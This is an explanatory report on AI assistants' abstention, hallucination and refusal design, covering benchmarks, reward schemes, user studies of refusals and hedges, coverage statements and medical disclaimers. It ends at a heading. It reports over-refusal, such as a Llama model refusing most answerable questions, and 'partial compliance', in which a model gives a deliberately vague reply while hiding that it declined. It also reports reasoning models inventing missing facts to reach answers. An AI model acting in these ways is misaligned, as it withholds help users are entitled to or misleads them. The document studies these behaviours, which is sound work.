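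Developers publish their own hallucination rates, which may use a different denominator or different questions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), early versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, and a version saved about two hours after the final announcement gave 2%. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision. Comparing such figures with those for AA-Omniscience requires knowing the questions, whether the model could search, and the denominator of the rate.

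Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall index of model ability, which weakens the claim that leaderboards reward only guessing. In June 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the index and avoiding hallucinations made up 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the second measure is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 would get 4.8 index points for accuracy and 2 for avoiding hallucinations. If it guessed on the 20 it had declined and got half of them right, it would get 5.6 and 0, a net loss of 1.2 points. But the same index gave 18% of its weight to Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, two tests that Kalai and colleagues list as giving no credit for abstaining.

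### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

The questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, but an assistant also has to recognise unanswerable ones, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the user hasn't given the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on more than 35,000 questions of this sort, drawn from 20 datasets that cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion and missing details.

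No model abstained well on every dataset. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models in the Llama 3 family abstained hardly any better than small ones. Models that were right more often on answerable questions tended to abstain better on some datasets and worse on others.

The most widely repeated finding is that training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average. That average comes from only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which Kirichenko and colleagues compared with versions that had not had the reasoning training. This isolates the effect of the training well, but two models are too few to show how large the effect is in general. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even on mathematics, the main focus of such training. For some problems, they invented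 the missing information and used it to reach an answer.

Increasing s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models' reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were definite anyway. The same happened with the models that Liu and colleagues tested on unsolvable mathematics problems. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

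A likely cause is that developers often train reasoning models on problems with a checkable answer, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the decision rule with a penalty of zero. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Training on example replies and then on people's preferences mostly improved abstention, except where the context lacked a necessary detail. The final stage, which used checkable rewards, made abstention worse.

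These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the automatic judge that identified abstentions agreed with people only 88% of the time. Newer results are similar but less consistent. In the *Minecraft* test, extended reasoning also made most models worse at abstaining. But o4-mini declined 3% of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini declined 63%, though both are reasoning models. Reasoning models can therefore learn to abstain, and whether they do seems to depend on what their training rewards.

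A company that can't retrain its model can still use instructions to help it abstain when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote instructions describing the situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. With these instructions, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should, with no significant rise in needless abstentions.

### Training a model to abstain

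In an early method, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer training questions with known answers. They then trained it to add "I am sure" after its answers to the questions it had got right and "I am unsure" after its answers to the rest.

The labels describe what the model knew when they were made, so some will be wrong if a developer later teaches it new facts. That training can also make the model hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. Sorting answers into two groups also fixes a single threshold, so a company can't set a stricter one for refunds than for station opening hours.

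The points from the decision rule can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A model that learns perfectly from this reward will answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

A model trained with a penalty for wrong answers can fail to learn when to decline if it can't yet tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining earns 0. If the model is right 20% of the time, answering everything earns an average of −0.6 points per question, so training may push it to decline every question. If it is right 60% of the time, answering everything earns +0.2, and it may never learn to decline. The developer therefore has to choose training questions and a penalty that let the model score higher by distinguishing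 its right answers from its wrong ones.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer together with its confidence *q*, and the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of 0.27. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36. It does best by stating its true chance of being right. The company can then choose a threshold for each kind of question after training, and change it without training the model again.

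### When refusals go too far

Training or instructions that reduce wrong answers can also make an assistant decline too often. In an extreme case from HalluLens, a test published by Bang, Ji and colleagues in 2025, one version of Llama 3.1, an older generation of model, refused 56.77% of the questions the test classed as answerable. Those questions came from Wikipedia, which the model had presumably seen in training. But a model can't always recall what it has seen, so some of these refusals may have been justified.

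A company can measure over-refusal more directly by asking the declined questions again and telling the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini allow such an estimate. When the model was told to guess, its refusal rate fell by 61.7 percentage points, while its rate of right answers rose by 5.8 points and its rate of wrong answers by 55.9. It would therefore have been right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined, with nearly ten wrong answers for each right one. Those refusals would do a user more harm than good only if she valued a right answer about ten times as much as she minded a wrong one.

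The same calculation gives a different result for Claude Opus 4.5. On ordinary questions it was right 37% of the time and wrong 30%, so it declined about a third. When told to guess, it was right 46% of the time, which suggests it could have answered roughly a quarter of the declined questions correctly. At a threshold of 50%, declining them was still the better choice on average. But an answer marked as a guess would have been more useful to a user who prefers a one-in-four guess to nothing, perhaps because she can check it in a minute.

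## Wording a limit so that the user can act on it

When an assistant withholds an answer and replies only "I'm unable to answer that question", the user can't tell whether to reword the question, give up or ask somebody else. A better reply shows her what is missing and where she might find it.

### Six replies to one question

Suppose a passenger asks the railway's assistant, "Can I take my bike on the 8.15 tomorrow?" The company allows bikes on its trains with a reservation, but not on the buses that replace trains during engineering work. The assistant has these rules but no information about tomorrow's engineering work, while the station staff have both.

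| Form | Reply | What the passenger learns about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I'm unable to answer that question." | That there is a gap, but not whether it concerns bikes, this train or her wording |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't answer that because I have no information about tomorrow's engineering work." | What is missing, but not that the assistant knows the rules on bikes |
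| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but you can probably take it if you reserve a space." | That the answer may be wrong, but not which part of it or why |
| Partial answer | "Our trains take bikes if you reserve a space, but replacement buses don't. I can't see whether a bus will replace the 8.15 tomorrow." | Which part the assistant covers and which it doesn't |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the 8.15 in the morning or in the evening?" | Nothing yet, though she will probably expect an answer to follow |
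| Referral | "Please ask the station staff, who know about changes to tomorrow's trains." | Where to find the answer, but not what the assistant knows |

The partial answer helps most here because it gives the passenger a rule she can use and a single fact to check. Adding the referral shows her where to check it. The reply should still be short and state the gap near the beginning. In the NPR test, Meta AI's caveat came in the sixth paragraph.

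The clarifying question is a poor choice here because the assistant has no information about engineering work in the morning or the evening. The passenger would answer and then get a refusal anyway. An assistant should ask for a detail only if some possible reply would let it answer. Asking for the dog's weight is useful because the assistant can then work out the dose.

A reason for not answering helps only if it is the real one, and a language model asked to explain its own refusal may make up a plausible one. Taking the reason from whichever part of the system stopped the answer is safer. If the out-of-scope detector stopped it, the assistant can say it deals only with trains and tickets, so the passenger knows that rewording won't help. If a search found nothing, another wording might work, and the assistant can suggest one. If the assistant has no tool for refunds, the passenger most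 needs to know that nobody has started processing her refund.

### How people rate refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what people think of an assistant that sometimes declines to answer. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each read 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with a reply to each. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a true answer, a false answer and a refusal for every question.

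Five groups of participants each saw 18 responses. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and two groups saw four each. The remaining responses were split evenly between true and false answers. In each pair of groups that saw the same number of refusals, one group read only "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same words. The other also read a reason, which was either that the assistant couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

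Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They noticed some of the errors, rating false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on another five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may value a definite answer even when they doubt it. That may be right, but judging from their averages, false answers still scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so many participants probably believed them at least in part.

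When there were only two refusals, giving reasons raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. With four refusals, participants saw each of the two reasons twice, which may have made them seem formulaic. Still, participants who had seen reasons were less negative about AI refusals when asked at the end, and this effect did not differ significantly between rare and frequent refusals. A company whose assistant often declines should still give reasons, but it shouldn't expect them to make up for poor coverage. Some users of the World Bank's AVA left for other tools after repeated refusals, even though AVA explained what was missing.

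Across all 18 replies, average satisfaction was 3.38 for people who saw no refusals and 3.21 for those who saw two refusals with reasons. The two refusals account for nearly all of this difference. If the other 16 replies had scored 3.38 and the refusals 1.91, the average would have been 3.22.

At the end, participants also rated the assistant as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups, so people can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the assistant. The exception was people with a strong *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, who rated the assistant that never declined 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so if an assistant guessed to please them, they would be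 less likely to notice its mistakes.

### A refusal marks one gap

Nahar and colleagues found that people did not judge an assistant's answers to be more accurate, or think the assistant more confident in them, when it sometimes declined to answer than when it never did. Frequent refusals did not lower their opinion of the other answers either. The assistant therefore didn't gain the kind of trust a doctor might gain by admitting that she can't explain one symptom.

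A refusal therefore showed participants one gap but did not change how they read the other answers. If the railway's assistant says it has no information about tomorrow's engineering work, the passenger probably won't be more critical of what it tells her about Welsh railcards. Even if it correctly declines nine questions, those refusals don't warn her that its answer to the tenth is invented.

Participants were right not to trust the other answers more, because half of those answers were false in every group. The researchers had decided in advance which questions the assistant would decline, so its refusals didn't screen out its worst answers. A real assistant with a good confidence signal does screen them out, which makes its remaining answers more accurate. The experiment can't show whether people would notice this over months of use. Because the replies came in random order, it also can't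 show whether a refusal makes people warier of the very next answer.

The low ratings for refusals also call for caution. Participants hadn't chosen the questions and had no particular need for the answers. The replies were written in advance, so participants couldn't reword a question or ask a follow-up. A false answer also did them no harm, whereas a passenger who arrives with a bike and finds a bus would rather the assistant had declined to answer.

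Satisfaction ratings also don't measure what people do with an answer. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and people accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. Anyone deciding how often an assistant should decline to answer needs to count mistakes like these as well as ratings.

### Styles of refusal

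Nahar and colleagues kept the wording of refusals almost constant, but earlier experiments varied it. In 2024, Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared several ways a model can deny a request. According to Nahar and colleagues, people found short denials without a justification more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Models of that period often gave short refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals, counted 144 bare ones from GPT-4o, 72% of which read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording more and usually give a reason. Some of the refused requests were about weapons and violent crime, where a developer may have good reason to keep the reply brief. But if an assistant uses the same sentence to report a missing document, the user may think she has asked for something forbidden.

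Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a wider range of styles. Each of 480 people rated eight replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful, depending on the motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes while imagining that they wanted them for a coffee-table book, or to offend somebody. Each reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of related information, or "partial compliance", which gave general information without the specifics.

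Participants liked full answers best and direct refusals least. Explanations and offers of related information came in between, with explanations slightly ahead, mainly because they seemed more transparent. Partial compliance was the most popular kind of refusal, with less than half the negative effect of a direct one. The motive participants were told to imagine made almost no difference to their ratings, which depended far more on whether the reply matched what they expected.

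This result doesn't apply directly to gaps in coverage. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and doesn't disclose the refusal. The railway's equivalent would be a friendly paragraph about cycling and trains that never mentions tomorrow's engineering work. The passenger might well like it, but she wouldn't learn that anything was missing. The experiment didn't include a reply that states the gap, as the partial answer in the table above does. Partial compliance may be popular partly because it hides the refusal, so a version that disclosed it could score lower.

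People may also react differently when an assistant lacks an answer than when it has one and won't give it. Zheng and colleagues studied only the second case. The ratings in the Nahar experiment suggest that people don't like a lack of information either, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

### What users make of a hedge

A hedge is a phrase that makes an answer sound less certain, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". The user gets the answer along with a warning.

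Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This may be because "I'm not sure" attributes the doubt to the assistant, while "it's not clear" could mean that nobody knows.

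*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase. The table gives a selection.

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
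| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Here the impersonal hedge put people off as much as the first-person one, but both phrases also contain "maybe", which alone could have caused the effect. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

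The larger differences are harder to dismiss, and they make hedges a crude way to express confidence. People relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", although "most likely" could mean a 60% or a 95% chance of being right. Almost nobody relied on an answer after "I'm not sure", the hedge that chat models produced most often. If an assistant uses that phrase for answers that are right 70% of the time, people will ignore many correct ones.

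A company can reduce this problem by allowing only a few hedges and linking each to an accuracy range measured in its audit. It can then test how often customers rely on answers containing each hedge and replace the hedges they misread. Attaching the hedge to the doubtful part of the answer also helps. "You can probably take your bike" makes the whole reply sound uncertain, although the rules are certain and the assistant lacks only the news about the 8.15.

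### Ratings as training data

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a separate *reward model* learns to predict how people rate replies, and its scores serve as the reward in training the assistant. This training can teach the assistant to sound certain and, if people prefer a false answer to a refusal, to guess.

Nahar and colleagues give the example of two replies to a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One is "State College", which is false. In the other, the assistant says it is not confident enough to answer. A rater may suspect that the first reply is wrong and still prefer it because it names a place.

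The experiment's averages show how strong this pressure could be. They imply a satisfaction of about 3.75 for a true answer and 3.0 for a false one. An answer with a chance *p* of being right therefore earns on average

3.0 + 0.75*p*,

while a refusal earns 1.91 at best. Even an answer that is certain to be false earns more than the refusal. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" at least treat it the same as a wrong answer, but these ratings put it more than a point lower.

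A developer could correct for this by deducting points from false answers before training. To make the assistant decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, the deduction would have to be about 2.9 points. For a threshold of 75%, it would have to be about 6.6 points, which is more than the range of the rating scale. Somebody would also have to check which answers were false, because satisfaction ratings alone don't show this.

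Nahar and colleagues didn't train a model, so this calculation shows an incentive rather than an observed effect. Developers' raters may also check facts, follow written guidelines or compare replies side by side, which could lead them to rate refusals less harshly. Rating whole sessions might create less pressure to guess, since the overall evaluations in the experiment hardly differed between the assistants that declined and the one that didn't.

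Reward models don't always follow users' tastes. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge. When the request came with a harmful motive, several gave their highest score to a direct refusal, which users disliked. They often scored partial compliance lowest of all the refusals. Developers have evidently made reward models favour refusing some harmful requests against users' preferences, so they could probably do the same for questions that a model can't answer. That would be harder in one way, because a rater can often recognise a harmful request by reading it but can't tell from a question whether the model knows the answer.

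### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of an unsure model

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and these favour admitting doubt even where ratings don't. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues cited OpenAI's Model Spec for the principle that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

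The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes a longer discussion of unclear instructions. It says a model should cover the possible readings if it can and ask for clarification when it needs to.

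Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. When it refuses a request, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It also shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best.

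Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the difference. The two documents have much the same rule for a model that is unsure of a fact, since both prohibit a confident guess. The constitution's rule on weakened answers would seem to exclude partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, although users preferred partial compliance to any other kind of refusal. But the constitution requires so little of a refusal that "I can't help with tomorrow's engineering work" would be enough, even though it doesn't tell the passenger whether the assistant lacks the information or the company doesn't allow it to discuss the subject.

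Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Spec as a target, and in the February 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues, models from both companies still guessed too often when the stated penalty for an error was high. A company that builds on one of these models can audit the replies that decline or hedge, recording whether each reply names what is missing, whether the reason it gives matches the part of the system that stopped the answer, and whether the suggested next step works.

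## Telling users in advance what an assistant covers

An assistant's maker can describe what it covers before people ask anything, perhaps in a greeting or on a page linked from the chat. Unlike a well-worded refusal, this description can also reach people whose questions the assistant would answer wrongly instead of declining. *Listening to the Voices* (Mildner, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 researchers, developers and frequent users of chatbots and voice assistants, in which setting expectations was one of five themes that emerged.

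### What each notice can express

| Shown before the first question | Limit it can express | What the user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of what the assistant can and can't do | Declared scope and available actions | How often it does these things correctly |
| Example questions | Kinds of request that work | Where each kind ends |
| List of topics or sources | Subjects it has no documents on | Gaps within a listed subject |
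| Cut-off or update date | Missing recent information | Which older facts are missing |
| General warning about mistakes | None in particular | Which answers to check |

Example questions can mislead users, because people extrapolate from a question that works to others that don't. Including an example of a request the assistant can't handle would show them roughly where the limit is. A cut-off date is hard to interpret if the assistant can also search the web, since it may find some later events and miss others. None of these notices helps much when a user asks an unanswerable question.

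### A coverage statement for a library

Suppose a county library has an assistant that opens with this greeting:

> Hello! Ask me anything about the library. I can make mistakes, so please check important information.

A more specific version might read:

> I can search the catalogue of all six branches, renew your loans and reserve books. I can't cancel fines. The catalogue is up to date as of last night, but it leaves out the local history collection. For questions about local churches, houses or families, you can email the archivist. I sometimes confuse editions of the same book, so it's best to check the year before you reserve one. You could ask, "Is there a large-print *Middlemarch* at Hill Street?"

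The woman who wants to know who built the village organ might well ask the first assistant and get a fluent answer. From the second greeting, she learns that the relevant collection is missing and whom to ask instead. That greeting also includes a limit on what the assistant can do about fines and a date for the catalogue. She can follow the instruction "check the year" in a few seconds, without having to work out what to check and how, as she would with "Check important information".

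In TechTarget's *Tackling the 'ask me anything' challenge of a conversational interface*, the IBM researchers Bob Moore and Raphael Arar advise makers to state an assistant's scope in its first turn and to let users ask "What can you do?" at any point. They think inviting users to "ask me anything" makes the problem worse. A language model that answers "What can you do?" freely may describe a service that doesn't exist, so the library should have it answer from a fixed list.

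*Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* recommends that hospitals and similar institutions state a chatbot's scope and limitations, the date of its sources, and how to report harmful content. The library's statement still doesn't explain how to report harmful content.

A specific statement can also be false. If the assistant still answers questions about village churches from the model's memory, the greeting describes a limit that the software doesn't enforce. Other parts of the greeting will go out of date when the library opens a branch or connects the assistant to the fines system. Software can fill in the date and the list of actions automatically, but the remark about editions comes from an audit, so somebody has to check it again whenever the model changes.

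### Microsoft's guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, by Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at Microsoft, gives the best-known advice on such statements. The first of its 18 guidelines is "Make clear what the system can do". The second is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", which means helping users understand how often it may make mistakes. The library's statement mostly follows the first guideline. Its remark about editions partly follows the second, though "sometimes" is vague.

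The researchers collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and academic papers, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut these to 20 guidelines. Eleven members of the team tested the guidelines on 13 products and reduced them to 18. Then 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, such as email services, navigation apps and voice assistants. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it violated one. Some participants confused the first two guidelines, so the team reworded them, and experts reviewed the revisions.

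Products usually followed the first guideline but often violated the second. Makers evidently find it easier to list features than to admit how often they fail. Even a product that follows the second guideline may tell users little. One participant said a music service followed it by introducing suggestions with "we think you'll like", which conveys some doubt but not how often the suggestions are wrong.

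This process tested whether practitioners could understand the guidelines and find examples of them, not whether users of a product that follows them better understand its limits. Microsoft (2019) also says on its printed guideline cards that the guidelines need not serve as a checklist and that bots and voice interfaces may need additional ones.

### Preparing people for a system that is often wrong

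In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested how telling users about an assistant in advance affects them. Their assistant highlighted meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. Before using it, people saw one or more of three things: a dial showing 50% accuracy, a table of example sentences showing how the assistant classified each one, or a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. The table included a likely mistake, with "Can we discuss in the morning?" classified as probably not a meeting request.

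In the first experiment, with 150 people, the dial lowered the accuracy people expected of the assistant from about 77% to 68%. This was only a third of the way to the true figure, even though the dial clearly showed that figure. The participants had just tried a short demonstration, which may have influenced them more than the number did. The examples made people feel that they understood the assistant better, but the experiment didn't test whether they could predict its mistakes.

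In the second experiment, 400 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions made ten errors. The first missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, while the second missed two and raised eight false alarms. Afterwards, people estimated the first version's accuracy at about 58% and the second's at 71%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to correct, since a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to schedule a missed meeting by hand. A single accuracy figure therefore leaves out something users care about, and the library would do better to tell them which kind of mistake its assistant tends to make.

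Preparing people made them more willing to accept the version that missed requests, but had no significant effect across both versions together. Acceptance included wanting to use the assistant and recommending it to friends, so this result doesn't show that people who had seen the dial caught more of the missed meetings.

The study also offers some evidence that people skip introductions. Right after the notice, participants had to answer a question about what they had just seen, and 34 of the 150 people in the first experiment failed it. In the second, 75 of 400 failed the attention checks. The participants were paid, and a customer in a hurry would probably take in less. Kocielnik and colleagues excluded the people who failed from their analysis, so their results describe only attentive participants.

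### What medical disclaimers do

A general warning doesn't have to list topics and rarely goes out of date. Most of the evidence on these warnings is about medical advice, where a *disclaimer* typically states that the assistant is not a doctor or can't replace one.

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people each read four questions about medicines to simulated voice assistants. Every answer would have been harmful to follow. For example, a person with asthma who was taking a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant listed aspirin among other painkillers. After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was no alternative to a doctor's advice. With this disclaimer, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases, compared with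 4 of 64 without it.

That is a large difference, but in 45 of the 64 cases with a disclaimer, people still planned to do something else. They said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of all 128 cases. The study was small and recorded only what people said they would do. The disclaimer also came after the answer, so the result may not apply to a warning in a greeting that users read minutes or weeks earlier.

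The assistants also repeated each question before answering, either correctly or garbled. People said they would follow the advice in 33 of 64 cases after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. A garbled repetition shows people that the assistant misunderstood the question, but a correct one made harmful advice more persuasive because people took being understood as a sign that the answer was sound.

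In interviews, some participants found the disclaimer responsible and reassuring. Others thought it stated the obvious or existed to protect the company, and some expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. Bickmore and colleagues recommend using such warnings only when the assistant detects that someone wants medical advice they plan to act on.

### The decline of the disclaimer

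Model developers seem to have removed most medical disclaimers from their models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. None of the 2025 models' answers about emergencies or drug interactions had one.

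The starting rate of disclaimers is uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and the four 2025 models average about 10%, so the rate fell by less than the paper reports.

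Disclaimer rates also vary between tests of the same model. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on mammograms, GPT-4o's rate fell from 11.7% to zero during 2024. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of X-rays of children's hips, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's replies. The two studies used different images and prompts, so neither result is a fixed property of the model.

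Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the assistant's own limits, not advice such as "see your doctor". In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted both. They sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies included advice to see a professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, but in 89% of its replies in this one, it told patients to see a professional without first waiting to see whether symptoms got worse. Some models therefore nearly always refer patients to a professional but rarely state that they aren't doctors.

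The referral is probably more useful to the patient because it gives her something to do. The models also referred patients more urgently when their symptoms were more serious, although Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals when only 40 questions described high-urgency cases. But a referral that comes with nearly every reply doesn't help the patient judge whether the rest of the reply is right. Reis and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of the advice.

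Disclaimers have the same weakness. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented cases. How often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful, so a patient who trusted only the answers without disclaimers would have been no safer.

A newer survey, Denecke and Gabarron's *But it sounded confident* (2026), found no consistent benefit from disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% without one. This is weak evidence against disclaimers, because six of the seven conversations that had one gave accurate advice, while half of the other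 eight gave inaccurate advice. The bad advice itself may have made people want a second opinion, even without a disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings tied to the symptom instead of generic ones, which seems sensible, although their survey didn't compare the two.

### Telling users when it matters

If people skip introductions and get used to warnings, the maker can tell them about each limit when they need to know it. The design firm Projects by IF, in its pattern *Show capabilities and limitations*, recommends stating the most important limits before first use and then reminding people of each one as they reach it.

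Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Conversational Agents*, tested reminders of this kind in a spoken assistant that helps people find recipes. When it failed to understand a request, the ordinary version asked the user to repeat it, while the other version explained what had gone wrong and what the user could do at that point. If someone added three ingredients one at a time, the second version also mentioned, once, that they could name several together. Each of the 52 people in the analysis used one version three times and rated after each session whether the assistant had each of six abilities, two of which it lacked.

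People who got the explanations averaged 5.6 words per sentence, compared with 4.8 in the other group, which suggests they put more into each request. But they were no better at saying what the assistant could do. On a scale from −6 to 6, their average score rose from 2.4 after the first session to 3.7 after the third, and the other group's rose from 2.7 to 3.7. Both groups learned mainly by using the assistant. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People may also have learned to use a feature without being able to name it, as Reimann and colleagues suggest.

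Using the assistant taught people less about what it couldn't do. When asked about abilities it lacked, they most often answered "I do not know". One participant asked it to read a recipe aloud and it didn't, but the participant couldn't be certain that it lacked the ability, because it had had some trouble understanding speech. An assistant that can't read recipes aloud should therefore say so when someone asks it to.

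The explanations sometimes misled people too. A language model rephrased the assistant's replies using the conversation so far. If someone asked for a winter recipe with carrots, the reply could mention winter even though the assistant could filter only by carrots. Repeating a request back can make an assistant seem to cover something it doesn't.

Reminders also depend on the software recognising that the user has reached a limit, which is the hard part. An opening statement doesn't, so each can warn users the other misses. Suppose 100 people want something from the library's local history collection. 80 of them take in the opening statement, roughly the share who passed the attention checks in the email experiments, and the software recognises 75 of the 100 questions. If the two failures are unrelated, five people get no warning from either. In practice the figure would be higher, because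 some people will have forgotten the opening statement by the time they ask.

A general-purpose assistant is harder to describe, because no short list could cover everything people use it for. Its maker can still list the actions it can take and the weak areas an audit has found. Most users don't need to know that an assistant is worse at local news in Hindi, and a greeting that listed every such weakness would be too long to read. The maker could instead show a warning to people who ask in Hindi about local news. The warning would appear on right and wrong answers alike, but it would reach the users whose answers are most likely to be wrong.

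## Marking doubtful passages and missing sources on screen

Marks on a reply can show a user which part to check, unlike a warning shown to everyone who asks about a subject the assistant covers poorly. But the marks are only as reliable as the signal used to place them, and users may assume that unmarked text is safe to trust.

### One answer with three kinds of support

Suppose the woman who asked about the village organ gets the reply "The church has a two-keyboard organ, which John Smith built in 1887." The sentence makes three claims, and nothing in it shows that they rest on different evidence. With marks, the screen might show this:

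| Claim | What the search found | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| The organ has two keyboards | A sentence on the parish website | A link that opens that sentence |
| It dates from 1887 | An unsigned forum post from 2009 | A dotted underline and "Weak source: forum post, 2009" |
| John Smith built it | Nothing | A red underline and "No source found" |

She can now confirm the keyboards with one click, treat the year as a lead, and ask the county archivist about Smith. The third mark is an assistant's closest equivalent to Wikipedia's red link.

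An interface can also show a confidence score for the whole reply, or highlight words where the model's confidence seems low. These marks usually depend on a confidence signal from the model, whereas the marks in the table depend on what the search found. A notice can add that a source is old or in another language.

### One score for the whole reply

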